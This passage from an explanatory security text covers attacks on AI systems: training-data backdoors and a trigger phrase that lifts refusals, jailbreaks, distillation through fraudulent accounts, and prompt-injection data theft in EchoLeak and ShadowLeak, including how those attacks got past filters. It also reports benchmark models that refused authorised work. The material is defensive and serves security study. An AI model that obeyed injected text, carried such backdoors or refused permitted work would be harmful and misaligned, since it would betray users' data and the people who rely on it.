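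To choose the direction in which to alter an input, the attacker needs to know something about the weights. Query limits and less detailed answers make this harder to learn from the service, but they do not stop an attacker who prepares the input on a substitute model and submits it once. Private training and data provenance are not designed for this problem. Developers can train a model on correctly labeled altered inputs, which helps against similar alterations. This makes training more expensive, often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and may leave the model vulnerable to alterations the developers did not think of.

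### Poisoning and data provenance

Users could poison the chatbot Tay in 2016 by talking to it. Most current language models learn from text on the public web, so an attacker can try to influence them by publishing web pages. Publishing a page on one's own site breaks no access rule, even if a developer's crawler later collects it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested what researchers had generally assumed, that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more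 than 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, which made no real difference to the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

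This result is limited to gibberish, a fairly harmless outcome that the researchers chose because they could measure it during training, and to models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small next to the largest current models. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened as clean training continued. Still, growing datasets make defense harder, because they give an attacker more places to hide the same 250 documents.

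Data provenance means keeping records of where each piece of training data came from, who supplied it and whether it has changed since. It can stop an attacker from adding data through an unapproved source or altering a file after collection. If somebody discovers a poisoned source later, the owner can use the records to identify which data to remove and which models to retrain. A hospital with a few thousand records mainly needs discipline to do this, but tracking provenance is expensive for a web-scale dataset, and a developer who accepts only well-documented sources has to give up a lot of useful text.

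Provenance also shows only where data came from, so it doesn't reveal a dishonest contributor to an approved source, such as a labeller who mislabels images on purpose. Spot checks are unlikely to find the poisoned data either. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on roughly 155 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Private training also helps little, because a guarantee about one record becomes extremely weak when extended to 250.

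### Jailbreaks defeat training, not a check

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests through training, in which developers show them many such requests paired with refusals. The model then refuses new requests that resemble those examples closely enough, which depends on each request's wording and context. A permission check also denies requests, but it bases the decision on who is asking and which operation they want, so rephrasing the request doesn't change the result.

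Souly and colleagues showed that a model's refusals depend on its training. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples in which it refused harmful questions unless they came with a trigger phrase, and the model learned to behave that way. As with gibberish, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. All users of such a model would have the same permissions, whether or not they knew the phrase.

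A jailbreak puts a request in a wording or context to which the model's refusals do not generalize. The user is allowed to send prompts, so no access check fails. More training can make jailbreaks harder to find but does not rule them out. Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability is a separate question, as is the case where the text comes from a web page that an agent reads.

Developers therefore add separate filters. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes classifiers that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block potentially harmful content. Such a filter can catch a harmful answer that the model's own training failed to prevent, so an attacker has to get past both. The filter is still a learned model that blocks some harmless content and misses some harmful content, and Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

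Access control can help if the owner applies it to the capability instead of the wording of queries. A company could offer a model that answers sensitive biology questions only to vetted laboratories, and give everyone else a model that lacks the knowledge. No rewording would get the answer out of the second model. However, removing knowledge may also damage harmless uses, and vetting shuts out legitimate researchers who cannot pass it. Query limits only slow down a user who tries one wording after another. Banning the user works as long as the owner can recognise them when they come back.

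### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can use it too, and does not need to recover the original model's weights, because the aim is a model that behaves similarly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would hardly stand out. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as any customer might. Anthropic says the pattern became clear only when variations of it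 arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, when it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, it was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

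Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls, so it has an interest in making the copying look serious. But the US government has made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It is less clear how much the copying helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits vary widely between capabilities and that most distillation is fairly benign, for example using a model to clean up existing data.

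Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. If a company barred by that rule gets access with false account details, everything it then sends is an access violation. The three agencies likewise write of "unauthorized access". A US company that opened an account under its own name and trained a rival model on the answers would be carrying out an attack within permitted access, because it would be using only its own right to query, even if Anthropic's terms forbid the purpose. Stricter identity checks could keep out the first company but not the second.

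#### Linking accounts

Linking accounts means identifying which ones belong to the same party, so that the model owner can count their queries together and ban them together. This fixes the main weakness of query limits. Anthropic found that the accounts it traced to DeepSeek had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because the companies making the requests spread them across all three.

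Some honest customers will be wrongly linked, for instance because they share a university network or buy through the same reseller. Linking also requires the owner to collect and share more information about everyone. Attackers can adapt to it as well. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Linking does not help against an attack small enough for one account, such as the 41 queries that copied a logistic model.

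#### Restricting the reasoning

Anthropic also made Claude's answers less useful for training copies. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning is especially valuable as training data. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports the company's measurements on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Copies trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4%, and copies trained only on summaries of it scored 71.8%. The summaries made the copies less accurate but left them fairly capable, much as coarser output did with the logistic models.

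The service returns the reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and their programs send it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. Under the three-question test, this makes the service a confused deputy, because it disclosed something to customers that it could read and they could not. A check could therefore fix this part of the problem, and the service now verifies that the reasoning comes back with the same conversation that produced it. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can also reuse it.

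The check applies to all accounts on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On some slightly older models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Many legitimate developers shorten long conversations or change an agent's tools partway through, and the check forces them to either rework their programs or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning. Continuing without that reasoning can use many more tokens (the pieces of text by which providers bill).

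Anthropic uses classifiers to block other attempts to extract the reasoning. 许 reports that they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests. That could still mean up to 1,000 mistakes per million legitimate requests, and the company has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. Accounts that keep trying get tighter limits. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers.

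Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. This figure counts reasoning tokens, according to the company's wording quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It does not measure how many ordinary answers distillers still collect, and a service cannot withhold those answers from people it accepts as customers.

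NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that model providers subtly alter their responses to users suspected of distillation. This would spoil some of the training data those users collect, but any honest customer under suspicion would also get worse answers without knowing why.

Providers may find it harder to justify suspecting a customer. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on its replies. Those prompts came from people asking ordinary questions, so a detector that looks for repetitive prompts about a few valuable skills would find much less.

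## Limiting what an attacker can do through an agent's permissions

An attacker who gets an agent to read mail, move files or send messages doesn't need permission to do those things, because the agent has it. The problem is older than language models. In the late 1970s, a customer of a timesharing company wiped out the company's billing records by using a compiler that had permission to write to them.

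### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that the company Tymshare kept in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about which language features people used to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

The file of billing records was in SYSX too. One customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there. UT Austin's lecture notes *Confused Deputy* point out that the access check succeeds.

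Hardy found a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but the programmers wrote that code before the directory had a name, and some people might have good reason to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. Hardy thought the code had been correct until Tymshare added the licence.

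The problem arose because the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer and the licence, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them. This solved the problem with the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. A file descriptor, the handle a program gets when it opens a file, is a common example. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having one.

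### Whose right is missing

In symbols, the confused-deputy condition from Siu and colleagues uses a set R of permitted pairs:

(user, target) ∉ R, (agent, target) ∈ R, and the agent accesses the target for the user.

In Hardy's story, the user is the customer, the agent is the compiler, and the target is the billing file. The condition is easy to check when the user has logged in, because a program can look up the user's own permissions before the agent acts.

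Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message from outside contains an indirect prompt injection, an instruction to forward the customer list. The employee and the agent are both allowed to read the list, so both pairs are in R and the condition fails. The condition covers this case only if "user" means whoever gave the instruction that the agent followed, which here is the stranger who wrote the message.

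That small change makes the condition much harder to check. A system can identify a user by their login, but it has no comparable way to identify who wrote the sentence that caused a model to act. Siu and colleagues call tracing an action to the inputs behind it an open problem, for which current methods give only coarse approximations. Their definition of injection also requires that the resulting action fail to serve the user's task, so an instruction like "bake at 350°F" in a recipe doesn't count.

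An agent can also misuse a right with no attacker involved. In another of their examples, a user asks a cooking assistant to suggest recipes, and it searches the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. The agent has permission to read the records, but the user did not want this search. The agent is not a confused deputy, because nobody is using it to get around a missing right. In R, the search looks the same as one the user asked for before a doctor's appointment.

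### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal a company's confidential data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the flaw, EchoLeak, as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker needed no account at the company and could not query Copilot (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), but Copilot could read what the employee could read.

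| Step | Right that made it work | What the right was for |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider emails the employee | Anyone may send the company mail | Ordinary correspondence |
| The employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents | Copilot may read whatever the employee may read | Answering the employee |
| Copilot's answer includes an image address with confidential data in it | Copilot may write answers, including images | Showing the employee the answer |
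| The employee's app loads the image | The app may load images from approved addresses | Displaying pictures |
| A Microsoft Teams service fetches the attacker's address | The service may fetch outside pages | Previewing links |

Every step used a permission that its holder had. An access check on the second step would have allowed Copilot's request because the employee's permissions covered it. Copilot put the data in the image address because it followed an instruction in a stranger's email, and the access policy did not specify what that stranger could tell Copilot to do.

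Microsoft also had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a block on images from unapproved addresses. To get past these, the researchers worded the email as a normal business request, used a form of link that the filter did not recognise, and went through the Teams service, which was on the approved list. That service was a second confused deputy. The app could not contact the attacker's server, but the service would do so for anyone who supplied the address. Engineers can fix that flaw by restricting what the service fetches, but there is no equally simple fix for a model that reads mail from strangers.

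Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, which is a slight overstatement. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, in which a malicious email led Copilot to collect sensitive messages and hide them in a link. The user had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak worked without a click once an employee asked Copilot a relevant question.

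*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same combination in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. In an attack called ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages in the user's Gmail account and visit a web address that contained them. The request came from the service's computers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring.

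### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up orders by surname and builds each query by pasting in whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can get the database to run it. A parameterised query prevents this by using a placeholder for the surname and sending the visitor's text to the database separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats the text as a surname whatever it contains.

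In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that language models have no equivalent of the separation between commands and values in a database. A language model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next. If a recruiter asks the model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden instruction are both parts of that sequence. Developers can help by training the model to favour the recruiter's text or by marking the CV as data, but the model still has no separate channel for commands.

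David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could fix Hardy's compiler, but David C argues that they can only make a language model's confusion less likely and less harmful, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, and keeping logs detailed enough to show failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. David C also warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them indefinitely.

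The argument covers only what happens inside the model. A program around the model may still be able to keep commands and values apart, and some of the more promising designs do roughly that.

### Is prompt injection an authorisation bypass?

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the agent has permission to read the attacker's text but not to take orders from it, so when it obeys, the attacker exercises the user's authority. On this view, the harm depends on how much authority the attacker can reach through the agent, and hardly at all on how clever the text is. A filter that catches most malicious text does not reduce that authority.

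They therefore recommend that the system label every input with its source, and that a check outside the model decide whether that source may prompt the requested action. An agent that has just read untrusted content should also need fresh authorisation before it writes anything. They accept that training and filters reduce the number of successful attacks, but point out that an attacker can keep trying. If a model obeys 2% of injected instructions and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

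The opposing view is that EchoLeak involved no bypass, because the policy allowed every access, and that the failure was the model following text it should have ignored. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, treats injection as a problem of content integrity, separate from authorisation, and argues that solving one would not solve the other. Even if no text could trick an agent, an organisation would still have to decide whether a user may see a report that three agents compiled from three databases, and an agent with perfect permissions could still be tricked into misusing them.

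People who see a successful attack as a failure of the agent's judgement try to improve that judgement. They train models to rank an operator's instructions above a user's, and a user's above those in a web page, or they add detectors. Such measures can work fairly well, but they can also reduce the number of legitimate tasks the agent completes. Siu and colleagues report results from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injected instructions in an agent's ordinary tasks. A detector cut successful attacks by 86%, but the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack fell from 69.0% to 41.5%. Methods that only marked or repeated parts of the prompt cut successful attacks by at most 28%.

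Much of the disagreement is about what belongs in the access policy. Copilot's software enforced a policy that covered the employee and the documents, and that policy allowed every access in EchoLeak. But few companies would agree to let strangers direct Copilot by email. If the owner writes down who may give the agent instructions, EchoLeak breaks a stated rule, and a program can try to enforce it. The bypass view is the better guide for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, because an attacker who can retry will eventually get past a safeguard that works 98% of the time. Some bad actions would still pass any such rule, as the judgement view holds.

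### Testing the model and the check separately

*SudoBench* (November 2026) measures how much each remedy helps. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios, and in each pair the agent should carry out a request in one scenario and refuse it in the other. In one pair, the user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, which include sending a client's contact list to a named employee. A verified colleague wrote the memo in one scenario, and an outsider wrote it in the other. Other pairs differ only in what the user is allowed to do. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

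| What the system provides | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about sources or permissions | 40% | 61% | 5.8% |
| Source labels and a list of permissions | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| The same, plus a check that blocks every unauthorised call | 100% | 63% | 63% |

The figures are averages over ten models from spring 2026, so the newest models may do better. In the first row, the two halves of each pair look identical to the model, so the 5.8% is due to chance. Information about sources and permissions made the models much better at refusing unauthorised requests, and the check blocked the rest. Neither helped much with authorised requests, more than a third of which still failed. In 22% of the failures the researchers audited, the model refused because the material was sensitive ("this is HR data"), although the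 user was entitled to it. Some of the other failures came from the test's five-turn limit.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the authorised requests and refused only 32% of the unauthorised ones. An attacker can also imitate the labels. When the researchers wrote a false source label or permission into a document, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs.

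The perfect check in the last row is partly hypothetical. A program can look up the answer when it depends on the user's permissions. But no access list is enough when the answer depends on who wrote the memo, because the program must identify which text caused the call. In those cases, the benchmark supplied the right answer.

### Giving the agent fewer rights

#### Acting with the user's rights

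The direct remedy for the salary request is to run the agent with the logged-in user's rights instead of its own. The personnel database then refuses the agent as it would refuse the employee. This requires the software around the model to track who is asking. *SudoBench* audits four related open-source programs that connect agents to chat channels and tools, including OpenClaw, and finds no check in any of them that compares a tool call with the user's permissions. OpenClaw's security policy assumes a single trusted operator, which is reasonable for a personal assistant but dangerous when several people share the agent.

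This rule would break some programs that need rights their users lack, as Hardy's compiler did to record its statistics. It also would not have prevented EchoLeak, because Copilot was already limited to what the employee could read.

David C relays a stricter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text drops to that party's privileges. Copilot would have had only a stranger's privileges once it read the email, so it could not have opened the internal documents. But if a customer asked where a parcel was, the agent could not look up the order unless the customer could too. Surapani and colleagues' requirement for fresh authorisation before writing is less strict, since the agent could still read the order and draft a reply. However, it relies on the designer recognising every kind of write, including cases like EchoLeak,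 where the write was a picture in an answer.

#### Narrow and expiring grants

An owner can also give the agent fewer permissions to begin with. *Delegation Without Trust* describes a broker, a program that issues tokens for particular tasks. When one agent passes part of its work to another, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the second agent's identity. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked second agent with an ordinary shared credential could reach all 8,100 actions in the environment. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average. The ratio means little, since 8,100 is just the size of the simulation, but with the broker, what a hijacked agent can reach depends on its task and doesn't grow with the company's systems.

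Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time. The researchers work for a company that sells such controls. They also examined three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none restricts delegated permissions by default.

A time limit on an access token is a weak control on a fast agent. An agent that makes five calls a second can make 1,500 before a five-minute token expires. Tallam describes a scheme that instead limits each token to a set number of calls, such as 20, however quickly the agent works. Long tasks then require repeated renewals.

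Narrowing an agent's permissions stops helping when the task requires a dangerous combination of them. An assistant that answers questions about someone's mail and documents has to read both, and the EchoLeak attack required little more than that access.

#### Capabilities

Hardy's capabilities tie permission to the specific item the user chose. If a user attaches a contract and picks a recipient from an address book, the app can give the agent a handle for each. An instruction in the contract to retrieve the payroll file will then fail, however persuasive it is, because the agent has no handle for that file.

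This works well when the user can point to everything the task needs. But a user who asks "what do we know about the Henderson project?" has not chosen any files, so the agent has to search for them. Searching requires the kind of broad access rights that capabilities are supposed to replace.

### Labels that follow the data

Permissions are assigned to users and programs, while information-flow control labels the data itself and keeps those labels attached as the data moves. The labels can therefore provide a record of where the text that influenced an action came from, which was part of what was missing in EchoLeak.

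#### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind, called FIDES, at Microsoft. It gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources, so anything made partly from untrusted text is untrusted, and a note based on one document for Ana and Ben and another for Ben and Carl may go only to Ben.

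Before an agent takes a consequential action, ordinary code compares the labels with the owner's policy. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one email contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Once that email enters the model's context, the context is labeled untrusted, and the policy forbids sending mail to an outside address under that label. The code therefore blocks the message even if the model tries to follow the attacker's instruction.

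The drawback is that a single email from a stranger gets the context labeled untrusted from then on, which may block harmless actions too. FIDES limits this by storing untrusted text in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs a fact from the text, a second model with no tools reads the text and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as a date, which leaves little room for an instruction.

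Hiding untrusted text from the agent works when the correct tool calls don't depend on what the text contains. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data independent. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data dependent because the agent has to read the list to know which tools to use. If a stranger can add items to that list, the agent must either act on untrusted text or stop.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the policy checks off, the extra machinery reduced task completions by 6.3%, and attacks got through because the labels protect only through policies that use them.

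#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design clearly.

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the account number and amount.
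3. The interpreter that runs the program stores both values with labels that record where they came from and who may read them.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The policy might require the user to confirm any account number that came from an email.

Text in the email cannot add a step, because the program is written before any model reads the email. As in a parameterised query, the command is fixed first and the values are supplied later. An attacker who controls the email can still change the account number, and only the policy in step 4 protects the user against that.

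An ordinary agent can call a tool and see what comes back, but CaMeL's planning model writes the program in advance, so it needs the format of the result before the call (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). Somebody has to document the output of every tool, though only once for each set of tools.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might set a variable called "rich" to true, change it to false if a secret account balance is at or below some threshold, then send an email if "rich" is still true. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the balance is above the threshold, that step never runs, "rich" keeps its public label, and the email reveals that the balance is high. A classic example of this leak dates from the 1970s.

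To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that secret data in its programs cannot influence public results. The proof does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL completed roughly half as many.

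#### What the protection costs

*CapLite* (2026) compares several defences on small language models, including its own, which does not rely on the model to write plans or policies.

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | about the same | 20 of 13,935 | 93,700 |
| DRIFT | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| IPIGuard | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
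| Progent | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |

An undefended agent used 28,000 tokens per task, and CaMeL more than tripled that. Agents with defences that let more attacks through also completed more tasks. All of the completion rates are low, partly because small models struggle with such tasks even without a defence, and they are weak evidence of how well a large model would do.

Costs rise further when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), running 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, cost $5.40 with CaMeL (about $0.32 per task) and $76.07 with FIDES (about $4.47 per task). These totals exclude the cost of the model that read the screen, which ran on the researchers' own machines. $4.47 may be a fair price for protecting a bank transfer, but few people would pay it to have an agent rename files.

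### Removing one of the three conditions

Data theft through an agent requires access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Tallam cites Bhattarai and Vu, who call this combination the "Lethal Trifecta". The agent's owner can prevent the theft by removing any one of the three, without having to trust the model's judgement or track labels.

Removing private data suits a research agent. If Deep Research had browsed the web without access to Gmail, ShadowLeak could not have stolen the user's email, but the user could not have asked for a report that drew on past correspondence. Removing untrusted content would mean, for example, that Copilot skips mail from outside the company. That restriction is acceptable for a tool that searches internal policies, but not for one that sorts a salesperson's inbox.

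The outward channel is often the easiest to give up, since most answers do not need external images or clickable links. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon closed a leak in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links. But it is difficult to find all the channels. Microsoft had already restricted links and images in Copilot, and the data still left through a Teams service that somebody had approved for another purpose.

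An owner can also separate the conditions in time. One agent session reads outside mail without access to internal files, and another works on internal files without seeing the mail. This separation fails if a person copies text from one session to the other or if the sessions share a memory.

This rule covers only theft. A malicious web page can get an agent to delete the user's files even if the agent has no outward channel and has read nothing private. To prevent that, the owner still has to limit what the agent can write.

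### Permitted actions done for the wrong reason

In the earlier memo example, a verified colleague might ask for a client's contact list to go to a named employee. If the user is permitted to send the list and the recipient is permitted to read it, then permissions, capabilities and labels all allow the agent to send it. If the recipient is preparing for a meeting with the client, sending the list is the agent's job. If the colleague and the recipient plan to take the client to a competitor, sending it helps them do so. The user, file, recipient and labels are identical in both cases, so a control that checks only those cannot distinguish them.

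Writing the reason into a rule is difficult. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that reads "use payment method ending in 9876" on a recipe page while ordering ingredients. The user may use that card, and paying serves the task. They count the purchase as a violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet their formal definition of a secure action appears to allow it. The definition allows instructions from an unverified source if the action serves the user's task, but it separately requires every action to serve the task, so the condition on sources never changes the result. An owner could add a rule that only the user may choose the card, but the user still wants the assistant to take the ingredients and quantities from the same page.

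Labels are similarly weak against false content. In the project summary example, FIDES can stop a malicious email from redirecting the message, but the email can still falsely state that the project is on schedule. If the policy lets the agent send the manager summaries of outside mail, the manager receives an inaccurate summary from the expected sender. Harm can also build up over several steps. An agent might have a sensible reason to copy a sensitive file into a code repository on Monday, and another to make the repository public on Thursday.

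In such cases, a second model or the user has to judge the purpose of the action. Attackers can try to fool the second model as well, and Costa and colleagues warn that users who are constantly asked for confirmation get tired and approve the requests. An owner who requires confirmation only for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients will get fewer but more careful answers, though nobody will review the agent's other actions.

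## Writing and testing a threat model that covers both kinds of attack

A threat model is a written account of what an owner wants to protect, from whom, what the attacker can do and which defences apply. Security teams ideally write one while they are still designing the system, when changes are easy to make. The usual method is good at finding access violations but needs additions to find attacks within permitted access and confused deputies.

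### Data-flow diagrams and STRIDE

*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes the method that Microsoft developed. A team first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's programs, its stored data, the people and outside systems it deals with, and the data flowing between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, the borders between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees, such as the internet and the company's own servers. The team then checks each part of the diagram for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*.

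| Threat | Meaning | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Doing something, then denying it | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data to unauthorised parties | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Availability |
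| Elevation of privilege | Gaining unauthorised privileges | Authorisation |

All six types of threat apply to programs. Only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to stored data and data flows, and only spoofing and repudiation apply to outside people and systems.

In the article's example, salespeople send accounting files from their laptops to a server that analyses them. This flow crosses a trust boundary, so the team asks whether somebody could alter the files on the way, read them, or stop the server from receiving them on the last day of a quarter. Another flow runs from the analysis program to its database, entirely inside the boundary. Hernan and colleagues would still examine this flow, but with less effort, although a strict theorist might ignore it because the owner trusts both ends.

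### What the method misses

Suppose a team applies STRIDE to the credit model on BigML that researchers copied with 1,150 queries. The queries come in from the internet, so the team examines that flow and confirms that customers have to log in, nobody can alter a query on the way, and a customer account cannot open the weights file. Each answer goes to a customer who is authorised to receive it, so there is no information disclosure as the table defines it. The team finds nothing wrong with the flow that carries the attack, because STRIDE is designed to find crossings without permission and the policy permits this one.

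A careful team could still catch the problem. Hernan and colleagues define confidentiality more loosely, as data being available only to the people "intended to access it", which would cover a copied model. Microsoft also tells teams to challenge assumptions such as "all authenticated users have benign intent". But in both cases somebody still has to think of the attack, and the diagram doesn't help them do that.

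Confused deputies are also easy to miss because the flow that carries the attacker's input can look internal. In the EchoLeak attack, the attacker's message was already in the employee's mailbox when Copilot retrieved it. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, drew eight trust zones and assumed that flows within each were secure, but it did cover prompt injection with the help of published attack catalogues.

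One remedy is to draw a boundary on the diagram where a program assembles the model's prompt. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) does this and classifies the threat as tampering, because the model may treat untrusted text as a trusted instruction. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also treats prompt assembly as a security boundary. An email then crosses one boundary when it enters the mailbox and another when it enters the prompt.

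*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tried three methods adapted for AI on a real business system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The method based on STRIDE missed prompt injection, while the other two flagged it in all four AI-assisted processes. None of the three identified excessive agency, giving an agent more permissions or independence than its task requires. This omission is serious because those permissions determine how much harm an injection can do. The system's developers still found these partial results useful, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", but the study covers only one system.

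### Microsoft's additions for machine learning

Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, extended Microsoft's method to machine learning. They put training data and the systems that store it inside the threat model, and told teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the data and its supplier. Their review questions include:

- If somebody poisoned your data, how would you know?
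- Could you trace a bad record to the point where it entered the dataset?
- Does the model return raw confidence scores that a caller could record and use to copy it?
- For each way of querying the model, could somebody use it to extract training data?

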